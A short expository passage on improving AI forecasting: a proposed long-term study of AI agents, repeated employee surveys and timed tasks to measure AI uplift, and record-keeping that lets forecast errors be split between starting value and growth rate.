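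*Do AI Agents need Preventive Care?* (2026) proposes a similar routine for the behaviour of AI agents, modelled on a study that has followed American nurses since 1976. Researchers would enrol a defined group of agents and follow them over time. However, the design excludes preview systems, and forecasters need data on the newest systems, which are often unreleased.

To measure uplift, companies could ask the same employees the same question every few months and time a random sample of their tasks with and without AI. The repeated answers would show growth in uplift if the bias in them stayed constant, and the timed tasks would show whether it had. METR's experience suggests that companies would have to prevent employees from withholding the tasks that AI does best.

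Forecasters would have to keep better records too. The National Research Council panel could recalculate old errors with the correct starting population because the one used in each projection was on record. To allow the same check, AI forecasters need to record their starting value, growth rate and intervals. Suppose a forecaster starts at 5 hours and predicts 24 by December, but the result is 60. Later tests show that the true starting value was 8. The forecast was 1.3 doublings too low, with 0.7 due to the starting value and 0.6 due to growth. If only the 24 and the 60 were on record, the forecaster would attribute the whole error to growth.
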